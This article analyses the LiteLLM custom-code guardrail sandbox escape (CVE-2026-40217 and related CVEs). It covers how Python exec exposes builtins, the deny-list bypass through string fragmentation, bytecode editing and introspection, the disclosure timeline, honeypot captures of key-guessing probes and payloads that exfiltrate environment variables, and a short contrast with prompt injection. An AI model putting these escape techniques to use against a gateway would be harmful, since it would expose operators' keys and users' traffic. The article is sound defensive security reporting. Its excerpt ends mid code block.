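# Code injection through custom Python guardrails in LLM gateways, and why text deny-lists fail as sandboxes

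## How an LLM gateway runs a guardrail written in Python

An LLM gateway is a server that passes requests between an organisation's applications and the providers of large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It stores the API keys for those providers' services, and it routes, logs and checks requests. Some gateways let users write these checks, called guardrails, as short Python programs that run inside the gateway. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, does this, and in 2026 security researchers showed that code submitted through the feature could take over the server (CVE-2026-40217). The problem predates LLMs, because any program that runs its users' code must keep that code away from everything else the program can access. In a gateway, that includes the API keys and the requests passing through it.

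### What the gateway holds

Companies use gateways mostly to simplify administration. Each model provider has its own interface, keys and bills, and without a gateway, a company with fifty applications would have to manage these separately for each one. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) gives the usual reasons for adopting one: a single interface across vendors, load balancing, and billing in one place. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes the gateway PayPal built for many internal teams. LiteLLM connects to more than 100 providers, according to *Breaking LiteLLM*, an analysis by the security company Obsidian Security.

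An application behind a gateway needs only one address and one key. The gateway authenticates the caller, picks one of the organisation's provider accounts and forwards the request, so the application never handles the provider's key. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, this also means the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate one to the provider. The gateway therefore holds each prompt and answer in memory as plain text before passing it on.

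The gateway's process (the running program, as the operating system manages it) therefore needs several secrets to do its job. LiteLLM's are typical:

| Secret | What it does | Where the process finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Master key | Gives administrator rights over the gateway | Environment variable |
| Provider keys | Authorise calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and the rest, at the organisation's expense | Environment variables, configuration file or database |
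| Database address | Gives the location of the database, with its user name and password | Environment variable |
| Salt key | Encrypts and decrypts the provider keys in the database | Environment variable |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a process when it starts, and any code in that process can normally read it. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* tells administrators to supply the master key and the salt key as environment variables.

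LiteLLM encrypts stored credentials with a key it derives by hashing the salt key, or the master key if the administrator has not set a salt key. Someone who stole only a copy of the database could not read the provider keys, though they could read the logs of requests and responses, which LiteLLM stores as plain text. Encryption does very little against code inside the gateway's process, because that code has both the database address and the salt key. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends a secret store for all these keys. This keeps them out of source code and shared files, but it has a similar limit because the running process still needs their values.

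### One request through a guardrail

A guardrail is a check on a request or response that allows, blocks, flags or changes it. LiteLLM has dozens of ready-made ones, many of which send the text to an outside service for inspection. It also has the custom-code guardrail, whose logic is program code that a user of the gateway submits. The first example in LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail*, the documentation for the feature, blocks US social security numbers. With comments added, the function looks like this:

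```python
def apply_guardrail(inputs, request_data, input_type):
    # go through each piece of text in the message
    for text in inputs["texts"]:
        # three digits, two digits, four digits, with hyphens between
        if regex_match(text, r"\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}"):
            return block("SSN detected")
    # no match anywhere
    return allow()
```

Suppose an application sends the message "My SSN is 123-45-6789" and names this guardrail in its request. The gateway first checks the application's key. Because the guardrail's mode is `pre_call`, the gateway then runs it before contacting the model provider. It passes the message text to the function in a list, `inputs["texts"]`. The `inputs` dictionary can also hold images, the tools that the model may use, and the full conversation. `request_data` contains the model's name and the identity of the user and team. `input_type` is "request"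 when the function receives a message bound for the model and "response" when it receives the model's reply.

When the function runs, `regex_match` compares the text with a regular expression, a compact description of a pattern of characters, and finds a match. The function returns `block("SSN detected")`, and the gateway rejects the request with that message. Here the check runs before the call to the model, so the number never leaves the organisation. With `during_call`, the check runs alongside the call, so the text may already be on its way to the provider. With `post_call`, the gateway checks only the answer.

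The guardrail can also return `flag` or `modify`. `flag` lets the message through unchanged but records a violation, which is useful for trying out a rule before enforcing it. `modify` replaces the content, for example by substituting "[SSN]" for the digits of a Social Security number.

LiteLLM, not Python, supplies `regex_match` and `block`, along with helper functions that parse JSON (a common text format for structured data), extract web addresses from text, detect program code and make HTTP requests. The HTTP helpers refuse to connect to private network addresses unless an administrator has listed the host. Because this check is inside the helpers, it constrains a guardrail only as long as the guardrail has no other way to open a connection.

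LiteLLM's stated restrictions are meant to guarantee that. Submitted code may not import modules, read or write files, or call `exec` or `eval`, and it may use only the functions that LiteLLM provides. Each run also has a time limit, 30 seconds by default. LiteLLM calls this environment a sandbox, the usual term for a mechanism meant to limit what code can do, even when the code's author is trying to get around the limits.

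### Why operators want code

An administrator can handle the social security example without writing any Python. The announcement of LiteLLM 1.79.3 lists a new built-in guardrail that blocks text matching keywords, regular expressions the administrator chooses, or a set of known patterns that includes social security numbers.

Some guardrail rules need logic that settings can't express. Cloudera, a data-platform company, sells Agent Studio, a tool for building LLM workflows. Cloudera's *Guardrail categories* lists three kinds of check: text patterns, a second LLM that scores the content, and custom Python functions. The Python functions are for checks the other two can't handle, and Cloudera's *Custom Guardrail* mentions tracking earlier events, calling external services and validating business rules. For example, a bank might want to block a message only if it contains a real account number,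 which requires looking the number up.

LiteLLM's own examples show how specific such rules can become. One parses the model's answer as JSON and blocks it if required fields are missing. Another replaces social security and credit card numbers in both requests and answers, but blocks database commands only in requests. A third sends the text to an external moderation service and lets the message through if the service does not respond. A vendor could add a setting for each of these choices, but customers would always need settings it had not yet added, and settings with conditions and exceptions turn into a programming language, usually a bad one. Code can also do more than check text. Dataiku's *Custom Guardrails* describes a similar feature in another data platform, where a guardrail can send an answer back to the model for rewriting or reply to the user directly.

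Wanting to write guardrails in code is reasonable, but the code doesn't necessarily need all of Python or have to run inside the gateway. Most of the examples above would need only a few text functions and one kind of network call.

### Code from the server's owner and code from the network

LiteLLM has two features with almost the same name that raise quite different security questions. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes the more traditional one, in which a developer writes a Python file, the server's operator places it next to the gateway's own files, and a line in the configuration file makes the gateway load it. The sample file imports Python's operating-system module and reads an environment variable. The code isn't sandboxed and doesn't need to be for security, because someone who can put files on the server and edit its configuration could change the gateway itself. Dataiku's guardrails,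 which developers package as plugins, are also installed as software.

The custom-code guardrail takes its program as a string of text. The server's owner can write that string in the configuration file, which changes little about who can run code on the machine, but the gateway also accepts it over the network. In the versions that Obsidian Security examined, one endpoint (an address on the server to which programs send requests) stored a new guardrail and compiled it at once for live traffic. Another was a playground where users could test code on sample input and see the result. Neither required the user to log in to the machine itself or install anything. The right to run code on the machine therefore depends on the gateway's own check of who is calling, and the organisation may not have meant to give control of the machine to everyone who administers the gateway through a web page.

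Cloudera's product is closer to this second arrangement. Users set up guardrails in a window of the web console, as Cloudera's *Configuring Guardrails* shows. A custom guardrail is a Python module with up to two functions, `pre_call` and `post_call`, each of which can return the message, changed or not, or raise an error that blocks the call. According to Cloudera, the module runs in an isolated Python virtual environment and cannot interfere with the main workflow's environment. A virtual environment is a separate set of installed Python packages, which keeps one program's libraries from clashing with another's. Its use here suggests that the guardrail probably runs in its own Python process, which would keep it from reaching the workflow's memory. But a virtual environment does not by itself limit which files a program can open, which computers it can contact or which user account it runs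 under, and Cloudera's description of the feature includes no such limits.

### How Python turns a string into a running program

Python has two built-in functions that run code supplied as text. `eval` evaluates a single expression and returns its value, so `eval("2 + 3")` returns 5. `exec` runs statements, such as assignments, loops and function definitions, and returns nothing. A guardrail is a function definition, which `eval` would reject with a syntax error, so the gateway has to use `exec`.

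Both functions accept a dictionary of names, which Python consults whenever the code mentions a variable or a function. (They accept a second dictionary for local names too. If the caller leaves it out, the first one does both jobs.) If the caller supplies no dictionary at all, the code runs with the names of whatever part of the program made the call, which in a gateway would include the gateway's own variables. With a dictionary, new definitions end up inside it:

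```python
names = {}
exec("def double(x): return 2 * x", names)
names["double"](21)        # 42
```

A gateway can load a guardrail in the same two steps. It runs the submitted text once with `exec`, then finds `apply_guardrail` in the dictionary and calls that function for each later request. Any statement outside the function runs when the guardrail loads, before there is a request to check.

Giving Python code a dictionary of names does not limit the code to those names. Python also makes a set of functions, the builtins, available to all code by default. Most are harmless, like `len`, which counts the items in a list or the characters in a string, but others import modules and open files. Python looks for the builtins under a special key in the dictionary, `__builtins__`. Python's official reference, *Built-in functions*, states that Python inserts this key if it is missing, so even code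 given an empty dictionary can use the builtins.

```python
names = {}
exec("n = len('gateway')", names)
names["n"]                   # 7
"__builtins__" in names      # True
```

Nobody put `len` in the dictionary, and the code found it anyway. For ordinary uses of `exec` this is what a programmer wants, as very little Python works without the builtins. For a sandbox it means that leaving something out has the opposite effect from the intended one. The programmer has to supply the key and give it a value, for instance an empty dictionary:

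```python
exec("n = len('gateway')", {"__builtins__": {}})
# NameError: name 'len' is not defined
```

This removes the names, but according to the same reference page it is not a security mechanism, because the code can still access all the builtins by other means.

In the LiteLLM code that Obsidian Security published, the function that compiled live guardrails copied a dictionary of helpers (`regex_match`, `block` and so on) and passed the copy to `exec`. A comment in the source described the result as a restricted environment containing only safe functions. But the dictionary had no `__builtins__` key, so Python added one, which gave every guardrail access to all of Python's built-ins. BerriAI, LiteLLM's developer, has since replaced this code.

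### What the submitted code shares with the gateway

An operating system grants memory, file permissions and network access to a process as a whole, not to individual functions inside it. A guardrail that the gateway runs with `exec` therefore has the same access as the gateway, unless something within Python restricts it. LiteLLM runs ordinary (synchronous) guardrails on a separate thread so that a slow one does not delay other requests, but this does not limit their access, because threads run inside one process and share its memory.

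The guardrail shares memory with the master key, the salt key, the database address and the prompts the gateway is processing for other users. It can open any file that the gateway can open, including a configuration file that contains provider keys. Its network connections come from the gateway's address, so a database that accepts connections only from the gateway will also accept them from the guardrail.

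The guardrail also runs under the gateway's user account. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that this account is root, the system administrator, in LiteLLM's default Docker image, the packaged version that many organisations deploy. A non-root variant exists, and Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* recommends running the gateway under an ordinary account. That would limit what hostile code could do to the rest of the container, but any account that can run the gateway can also read its secrets. Keeping those secrets from the guardrail requires either a Python sandbox that code cannot escape or a separate worker process that never receives them.

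## The 2026 LiteLLM vulnerability and the attempts to exploit it

CVE-2026-40217, an entry in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, covers two ways of taking over a LiteLLM server with guardrail code. An attacker could submit the code through the test endpoint, a playground where users try code out, or through the endpoints that create and update live guardrails. LiteLLM searched the text of test code for forbidden words before running it, but Obsidian Security found that it ran live code without any such search.

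The live endpoints needed a filter more than the test endpoint did, because a live guardrail stays in the gateway and can run on every user's requests. LiteLLM runs test code only once and does not keep it.

### How the code got out of the sandbox

*Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026), an advisory from the German security company X41 D-Sec, covers the test endpoint. LiteLLM filtered code there with a deny-list, using regular expressions to block import statements and the names of certain Python internals while permitting everything else. This stopped simple attempts. When Zenity Labs later submitted a guardrail with an ordinary import statement, LiteLLM refused to run it and reported a security violation.

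X41 got past the filter with string fragmentation, in which code assembles a forbidden word from pieces while it runs. A search for "password" does not find `"pass" + "word"`. Fragmentation alone was not enough, because Python code normally has to write out the name of an attribute (a named part of an object) to read it, and the filter would detect that name. X41 avoided this by putting the forbidden names into bytecode, the simpler instructions that Python compiles source text into and then runs. A running program can make an altered copy of a function's bytecode, so X41's code copied one of its own functions after the search had finished and added the names to the copy.

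The code also needed a way to reach Python's builtins. LiteLLM's helpers, such as `regex_match`, provided one because they are ordinary Python functions from its source code. A Python function keeps a link to the module that defined it, and that module has all the builtins. Code can follow this link by introspection, a language's ability to examine its own running objects. X41's demonstration did so, then ran a command that prints the current user's name. The reply showed that the command had run as root.

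Attackers could exploit the live endpoints without such tricks, because live guardrails already had the builtins and no filter checked the code. Obsidian Security's demonstration needed only a single plain line outside the guardrail function, which ran as soon as the gateway loaded the guardrail.

### Eight weeks from discovery to publication

Markus Vervier of X41 D-Sec found the problem and wrote a working demonstration on 13 February 2026. BerriAI acknowledged the report on 18 February and expected a fix by the end of the following week. On 19 February, Obsidian Security independently reported the live endpoints, along with two flaws in LiteLLM's handling of user permissions. It sent the report by email and through Huntr, a website for reporting vulnerabilities.

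BerriAI merged a first patch on 24 February, within the timeframe it had given X41. Two days later, Obsidian Security opened a public GitHub issue to ask whether its email had arrived, and on 1 April it was still waiting for an answer. X41 asked about progress on 20 March, and its follow-up to the technical contact four days later bounced. LiteLLM's security posts mention a supply-chain incident in March (an attack on the way software is delivered to users), after which the company brought in outside auditors. This may explain some of the silence.

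On 25 March, X41 brought in the distros list, a private mailing list where Linux distributors prepare for vulnerabilities that are not yet public. The list sets a maximum embargo, or period of secrecy. BerriAI acknowledged the report again on 26 March and on 6 April, when it asked X41 to resubmit it through GitHub. X41 and list members replied that the embargo would end on 8 April. X41 disclosed the vulnerability that day with a complete exploit, when users had no patch to install.

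X41 D-Sec also sent the advisory to the public oss-security mailing list, just after midnight on 9 April in Central Europe. The workarounds section of the emailed copy was empty. About a day later, Solar Designer (2026) copied the workarounds from X41's website into a reply on the list, *Re*. They were to block the test endpoint in the web server in front of the gateway, keep the management interface off untrusted networks, restrict the master key to trusted administrators, and stop running LiteLLM as root. BerriAI's own advisory later suggested only the first. Blocking the test endpoint did not protect the live endpoints, which also accepted code.

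X41 published the exploit before a patch was available, which gave attackers about two weeks to use it before the first stable release with a fix. But X41 had already waited almost eight weeks, and BerriAI replaced the sandbox one week after publication. The deadline seems to have prompted the fix after earlier messages had failed to.

### What the February patch left open

According to Obsidian Security, the 24 February patch required the administrator role at every endpoint that compiles guardrail code and removed the builtins from the dictionary in which the code ran. Version 1.82.0 was the first stable release with these changes. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821*, it also ran live guardrail code through the same safety checks as test code.

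These changes would have blocked Obsidian Security's one-line demonstration. They did little against X41's, which took the builtins from a helper function and did not need the ones in the dictionary. Both routes were now protected by the deny-list that X41 had already bypassed. The patch limited who could submit hostile code more than what the code could do, and until late April other flaws still let some ordinary users make themselves administrators.

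A laboratory test by Zenity Labs supports this reading. Its researchers escaped from the sandbox in version 1.83.0, which came out after the patch. They attribute the escape partly to Python automatically adding missing builtins, but if Obsidian Security describes the patch correctly, LiteLLM had already fixed that by 1.83.0. The remaining route through the helper functions was enough for the escape.

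A LiteLLM contributor proposed a different fix, which would have checked the code's syntax tree, the structured form a parser produces from source code. CodSpeed's *security*, a page of performance measurements for the proposal, lists it as closed. On 15 April BerriAI removed the deny-list and replaced the sandbox with one based on RestrictedPython, a library that accepts only a subset of Python.

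The live endpoints later received their own identifier, CVE-2026-59821. Obsidian Security had not requested a separate identifier and had treated both routes as CVE-2026-40217. *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), the record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 8 July as the publication date, more than four months after the first patch. According to BerriAI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM could treat callers as administrators if the operator had never set a master key, so an attacker might need no credential. BerriAI rated the flaw low in severity, while Red Hat rated it important because a successful attack gives full control of the gateway's process.

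The advisory lists CVE-2026-59821 as fixed in 1.82.0. This is correct if the flaw was that live code skipped the checks applied to test code. But those checks did not work, so the escape should also have worked through the live endpoints of 1.82.0, although Zenity Labs tested only the test endpoint. This is easy to miss because the case is split between two CVEs. The official description of CVE-2026-40217 mentions only the test endpoint, so an administrator who had installed 1.82.0 and blocked that endpoint could reasonably have believed that both problems were solved.

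### Which version contains the repair

Sources differ on which version fixed CVE-2026-40217. The text of BerriAI's advisory, as reproduced by OSV, gives 1.83.11, but the advisory links to 1.83.10-stable as the patched release. The structured data in the OSV entry, which automated scanners read, also gives 1.83.10, as does GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026). Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) gives 1.83.9. The original CVE record, as shown in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), covers LiteLLM "through 2026-04-08". It uses a date instead of a version number because no fixed version existed when the record was published.

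LiteLLM's change lists explain most of the disagreement. LiteLLM included the new sandbox in the 1.83.9 nightly build, an early build released ahead of the next stable version. LiteLLM's *v1.83.10*, the notes for the stable release of 22 April, lists the same change because it covers everything since the previous stable version, 1.83.7. Snyk is therefore probably right about where the code first appeared, and 1.83.10 is the first stable version that has it. The number 1.83.11 may be a mistake.

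| LiteLLM version | Code for live guardrails | Code sent for a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.81.8 to 1.81.16 | No filter, builtins available | Deny-list |
| 1.82.0 to 1.83.8 | Deny-list, builtins removed, administrators only | Deny-list, builtins removed, administrators only |
| 1.83.9 nightly build and later | RestrictedPython | RestrictedPython |

The table starts at 1.81.8 because OSV lists it as the first version affected by CVE-2026-40217. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists every version before 1.82.0 as vulnerable to the second flaw. That range is probably too wide, because OSV marks the starting version as unknown and scanners treat an unknown start as "all earlier versions".

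An operator choosing a version today should choose a release later than 1.83.10. Obsidian Security recommends at least 1.83.14-stable, which also fixes the permission flaws it reported. LiteLLM later disclosed an authentication bypass, fixed in 1.84.0, that let callers reach management endpoints without a key under certain conditions. In October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's release pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0, which the company has since withdrawn.

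Upgrading also does not remove anything an intruder has left behind. Obsidian Security advises operators to review every custom-code guardrail on the gateway and the callbacks. Callbacks are pieces of code that LiteLLM loads from its configuration file and can run on every request, and they do not appear in the administrator's web page. Any keys the intruder copied remain valid until someone replaces them. An intruder who controls the gateway can also alter the answers that pass through it, including the instructions that AI agents receive to use their tools.

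### Requests to Zenity's decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks vulnerable but holds nothing valuable, used to record what attackers do. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security products for AI systems, set up a network of honeypots that imitated AI gateways, agents, and servers that run models. It hosted them with several cloud providers in different parts of the world. According to Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, spreading them across locations helps to distinguish internet-wide scans from targeted attacks.

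Between 15 April and 24 May 2026, these decoys received 569 requests to LiteLLM's guardrail test endpoint, as Avishai Efrat and Ayush RoyChowdhury of Zenity Labs reported on 30 June. Of these, 520 arrived on the first day, all with the same guardrail:

```python
def apply_guardrail(i, r, t):
    return {"probe": 1}
```

This code is harmless. If the reply contained the marker, the sender knew that the gateway had accepted the key and would run an outsider's Python code.

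The senders tried 47 different master keys, all guesses at values an administrator might have copied from an example or made up in a hurry. One was `sk-1234`, the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. Another 64 requests had an empty key field. These might have worked on a server with no master key, where LiteLLM may treat callers as administrators, according to BerriAI's advisory on CVE-2026-59821.

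Actual attacks came in May, from different addresses, and made up at most 49 of the 569 requests. One guardrail put the gateway's environment variables in its return value so that the test endpoint would send back the secrets they contained. Another started an operating-system command in the background and, according to a comment in Chinese, did not wait for it to finish, which avoided the endpoint's time limit of about five seconds. Two cruder versions contained ordinary import statements, which the deny-list would have blocked.

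To check whether the more careful versions worked, the researchers replayed them against their own copy of LiteLLM 1.83.0, with a valid master key set and a made-up secret in an environment variable. Both guardrails passed the deny-list. The first returned the whole environment, including the planted secret, and the second ran its command. So attackers had working exploits for a version that already included the February patch.

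At least one attacker had probably read X41's advisory. The captured code for stealing environment variables splits a forbidden word into the same fragments as X41's demonstration. One of the guessed keys, `sk-litellm-master-key`, is also the key X41 chose for its test server. The background command reached the builtins in a different way, so whoever wrote it had either adapted X41's method or found another source.

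In the autumn of 2026, LiteLLM announced that it would first distribute fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately, because attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an exploit. That policy would have made little difference here, because the exploit was public a week before BerriAI merged the fix.

Zenity Labs counts five days between disclosure and exploitation, from the CVE record of 10 April to the probes of 15 April. X41 had published its advisory two days before the record, which makes the interval seven days. More importantly, the probes did not try to escape from the sandbox, and attempts to do so came at least three weeks after the advisory. Zenity Labs also says the fix shipped on 15 April, but BerriAI only merged it that day. Operators who install only stable releases could not get the fix until a week after the probing began.

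*Proof Over Prediction*, Zenity's summary for a wider audience, interprets the escalation from probes to commands as a practised series of steps rather than opportunistic scanning. The data seem to fit scanning at least as well. More than nine-tenths of the requests were identical, the keys were common defaults, and the later attacks came from other addresses, so the attackers may have had no connection with whoever sent the probes. Six of the eight addresses also appeared in other activity against Zenity's LiteLLM decoys, which suggests that people were trying whatever they knew about LiteLLM.

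### What a decoy can show about real intrusions

These requests show that people were searching for LiteLLM gateways with default keys and that some of them could take over a vulnerable one, but not that anyone took over a real gateway. For the attacks to work, a gateway had to be reachable from the internet, run an affected version and have a guessable master key. A honeypot can imitate these conditions, so counting requests to honeypots does not show how many real gateways met them.

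The total number of requests is also a poor measure of interest, because it depends on the number of decoys. A script that tried 47 keys on each of 11 decoys would send 517 requests, and it would send twice as many if there were 22 decoys. Counting addresses doesn't reliably show how many attackers there were, since one attacker can use several addresses and different attackers can rent the same server at different times.

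Honeypots also miss attackers who have stolen a particular company's master key or already work there as administrators, since they have no reason to send anything to a decoy. Attackers who do visit may not reveal much. Zenity Labs has to limit what a successful attack on a decoy can reach so that the attacker can't use the machine against other people, but an attacker who notices the limits is likely to leave.

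After GreyNoise, another security company, published details of activity against decoy AI systems, Zenity searched its customers' records for the same network addresses, test questions and domains. It found no matches. This does not prove that the customers were safe, because attackers change addresses and Zenity sees only part of what its customers run. It is still a reason not to treat traffic to decoys as a sample of successful intrusions.

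X41, Obsidian Security and Zenity Labs report no victims of CVE-2026-40217. In mid-May, OpenCVE's record showed that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59821* reported in November that the company's sensors had recorded no attacks on the live endpoints, but cautioned that this was not evidence of safety. Evidence of actual harm would have to come from other sources, such as a company that found hostile guardrails on its gateway or an investigation of stolen provider keys.

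Other flaws in LiteLLM attracted more attention. Zenity's network recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts, and almost 3,000 of them targeted LiteLLM's connection test to try to make the gateway send its keys to the attackers' server. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which used separate honeypots, describes attacks on the endpoints for testing connections to external tool servers. LiteLLM ran the command in the submitted settings to see whether the tool server would start, and attackers submitted a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner. That flaw entered the US catalogue in June, and outside researchers have linked it to a ransomware group. Wiz also saw attackers try to read the master key from LiteLLM's Python modules, which hostile guardrail code would have been able to access from the start.

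All three features let an administrator try a setting before saving it. To do this, they must act on the submitted setting immediately and report the result, and this immediate feedback also helps an attacker.

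## When running submitted code is code injection

LiteLLM built its custom-code guardrail to run Python that users submit, so an attack on the feature can look much like ordinary use. Code injection means making a program run instructions that the person supplying them was not entitled to run. Whether CVE-2026-40217 fits this definition depends on who sent the code and how much power a gateway administrator should have over the server.

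### Code where a program expected data

MITRE's *CWE-94*, the entry for code injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the programming mistake. A program builds all or part of a piece of code from outside input, and it fails to neutralise anything in the input that could change the syntax or behaviour of the code it was meant to run. MITRE's *CWE-95* covers a narrower case called eval injection, in which the program passes the input to a function such as `eval` without first dealing with any code it contains. Both entries use the example of a script that adds up numbers. A shorter version would be:

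```python
numbers = eval(input("Numbers, separated by commas: "))
print(sum(numbers))
```

A program that passes user input to `eval` and adds the two resulting numbers returns 7 for `3, 4`. It also returns 7 for `len("abc"), 4`, because Python runs the function call and uses its result, 3. The programmer wanted only digits, but `eval` accepts any Python expression, including one that deletes files.

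MITRE warns that people often misapply CWE-94 to any flaw that lets an attacker run code. Dozens of weaknesses can have that result, but CWE-94 applies only when the program constructs code on purpose. This makes the LiteLLM flaws hard to classify. GitLab files CVE-2026-59821, the flaw in the live endpoints, under CWE-94, although the input was the whole program and LiteLLM built no code around it. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) instead puts CVE-2026-40217 under CWE-913, a broader class for poor control over code resources that a program manages as it runs, and CWE-420, for programs that protect one way in and leave another unprotected. CWE-420 would suit the live endpoints better, since LiteLLM ran their code without the filter it applied to tests.

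Prompt injection is a different attack. The attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a web page or a support ticket, and succeeds if the model follows them. The two attacks can occur together, as in one of MITRE's examples for CWE-94, where a maths component in an LLM framework translated a user's input into a Python expression and passed it to `exec`. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the model to write harmful code, and the code injection would happen when the program ran it. Without the `exec` call, the attacker would get only text back. LiteLLM's guardrail flaws don't involve a model, so an attacker could exploit them even on a gateway that had never contacted a provider.

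Authorised execution is not an attack. For example, when a server's owner installs a guardrail file alongside the gateway, the code can do nothing the owner couldn't already do.

### A configuration file and a guardrail

CVE-2024-45858 was a clear case of eval injection in Guardrails AI, an open-source Python framework for checking the output of LLMs. Developers could describe checks in a RAIL file, an XML configuration file, and give each check arguments such as a maximum length. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) explains that if an argument was in curly braces, the framework removed the braces and passed the contents to `eval`.

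A comment in the source code describes such arguments as Python expressions, so the developers knew they were evaluating code. They had apparently assumed that whoever loaded a RAIL file had also written it. HiddenLayer pointed out that a user might load a file recommended on a forum, expecting it to contain only settings, and the file's author could then run any Python code on the user's computer. HiddenLayer's demonstration file printed a message.

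HiddenLayer rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. The attacker needed no account on the victim's computer, but the victim had to open the file. Guardrails AI released a fix in version 0.5.10 on 17 September 2024, ten weeks after HiddenLayer first made contact. NVD's *CVE-2024-45858 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw under CWE-95.

LiteLLM's guardrail feature was meant to accept code. The request field was called `custom_code`, and X41's advisory, archived by Openwall (2026), says the feature lets administrators define Python code. The flaw was that LiteLLM failed to limit what that code could do. A file format that treated arguments purely as data would have prevented the Guardrails AI flaw with little disruption to users, but the same change to LiteLLM would remove the feature.

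Permission to submit code therefore does not include permission to access everything the code can reach. LiteLLM let administrators submit guardrails, and its documentation said that guardrails could not import modules or read files. Code that escapes the sandbox and reads the gateway's secrets exceeds that permission, so it is code injection by the definition above, even when an administrator submits it. This assumes that the sandbox was a limit on administrators' authority. If it was only a guard against accidents, an administrator who bypassed it did nothing that the role did not already allow.

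### The case for trusting administrators

The argument that an administrator's code cannot be a vulnerability goes roughly as follows:

1. Only administrators can submit guardrail code.
2. Administrators already control the gateway, including its settings and the traffic that passes through it.
3. Control of the gateway amounts to control of the server it runs on.
4. Someone who uses a power they already have has not broken into anything.

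An administrator who escapes the sandbox therefore gains nothing, and the escape is at most a missing precaution. BerriAI has reasoned similarly about another LiteLLM function, the connection test. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* includes a flaw in this test that let a privileged caller make the gateway read files from its own disk. Because the caller already needed privileged access, BerriAI treated the flaw as a matter of defence in depth, meaning an extra layer of protection behind the main one.

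LiteLLM can connect models to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and an administrator can register a tool server that LiteLLM starts as a program on its own machine. An allow-list limits which commands can start these servers, but Obsidian Security showed that in version 1.88.0, released after the guardrail fix, a permitted command could start other programs as root. Obsidian Security calls this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises organisations to treat the administrator role as access to the host. As long as this route is open, a better guardrail sandbox does little to stop an administrator who is determined to take over the server.

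LiteLLM's administrator role may allow more than an organisation intended to grant. In a large company, one team might run the servers while another manages models, budgets and guardrails through the gateway's web page. The second team doesn't need the database password or any cloud credentials on the machine to do its job. Zenity Labs makes the same distinction between the master key, which gives access to the gateway, and the sandbox escape, which turns that access into control of the server underneath.

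The difference matters even for the provider keys, which an administrator can already use through the gateway. An administrator who copies a key can use it outside the gateway, where the budgets and logs don't apply, and can keep using it after losing the administrator role. MITRE also notes that systems often keep no log of what injected code does.

Trusting an administrator is also different from trusting the code they submit. An administrator who copies a guardrail from a forum or asks a model to write one is in much the same position as the Guardrails AI user who loaded a stranger's file. Even well-meant code can expose secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that when a custom guardrail returned the full request data, the gateway could write callers' API keys into its logs as plain text. A sandbox that limits what a guardrail can read and return protects honest administrators from such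 code.

The argument works best for a small team in which the same people run the server and the gateway and write their own guardrails. If different people run the server and the gateway, controlling the gateway should not give someone control of the server. In either case, the argument fails if anyone other than an administrator can submit the code.

### Who holds the master key

A gateway checks only that a master key is correct, not who is using it, and many LiteLLM operators have used the publicly known key `sk-1234`. According to Zenity Labs, this example key from the documentation also appears in the sample environment variable file that comes with the software.

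In February 2026, the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Of those 294, 191 required no authentication at all, and the other 103 checked keys but had apparently kept the default. Wiz also found that on versions older than 1.82.0, one request with that key was enough to run code as root in the gateway's container.

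Some of the 294 gateways may have run versions that predate the custom-code guardrail, so they would not have been open to this attack. The scan also left out gateways on internal networks, where a default key would be just as useful to an employee or an intruder already inside. Still, nearly one in ten is too many to safely assume that only administrators can submit code to gateways on the internet.

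LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as running a gateway with no master key. This rule is reasonable for deciding which reports earn a reward, but a gateway without a key is just as vulnerable when its owner is at fault. The software could also make this mistake less common by generating a random master key during installation or refusing to start without one.

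Even a strong key can leak, as happened with LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform, a separate product that also has a master key. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, a configuration file containing the key went into a public code repository on 27 May 2026. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but did not cancel the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and take a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This gave the attacker access to all of the organisation's repositories and led to the malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October. The attack did not involve a guardrail flaw, but the platform treated anyone who held the key as an administrator and stored a token with far more power than it needed.

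### How ordinary users became administrators

Some LiteLLM users could get administrator powers without a master key. An `internal_user`, the default role, can call models and create keys for personal use. An `org_admin` manages one organisation within the gateway, and a `proxy_admin` manages the whole gateway. For each request, a central check, which Obsidian Security calls the route gate, decides whether the caller may use the requested endpoint. The endpoint can then check whether the caller may do what the request asks.

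CVE-2026-47101 was a flaw in the central check. Each key can have a list, `allowed_routes`, of the endpoints it may call. The list was supposed to restrict the key, so that a program which only needs to call models can do nothing else. Obsidian Security found that it could also add permissions. If the user's role did not permit an endpoint, the gateway looked for the endpoint in the key's list and let the request through if it was there. Only afterwards did it apply the list as a restriction. In simplified form:

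```python
# how LiteLLM combined the role and the list
allowed = (role_permits or in_list) and (list_is_empty or in_list)

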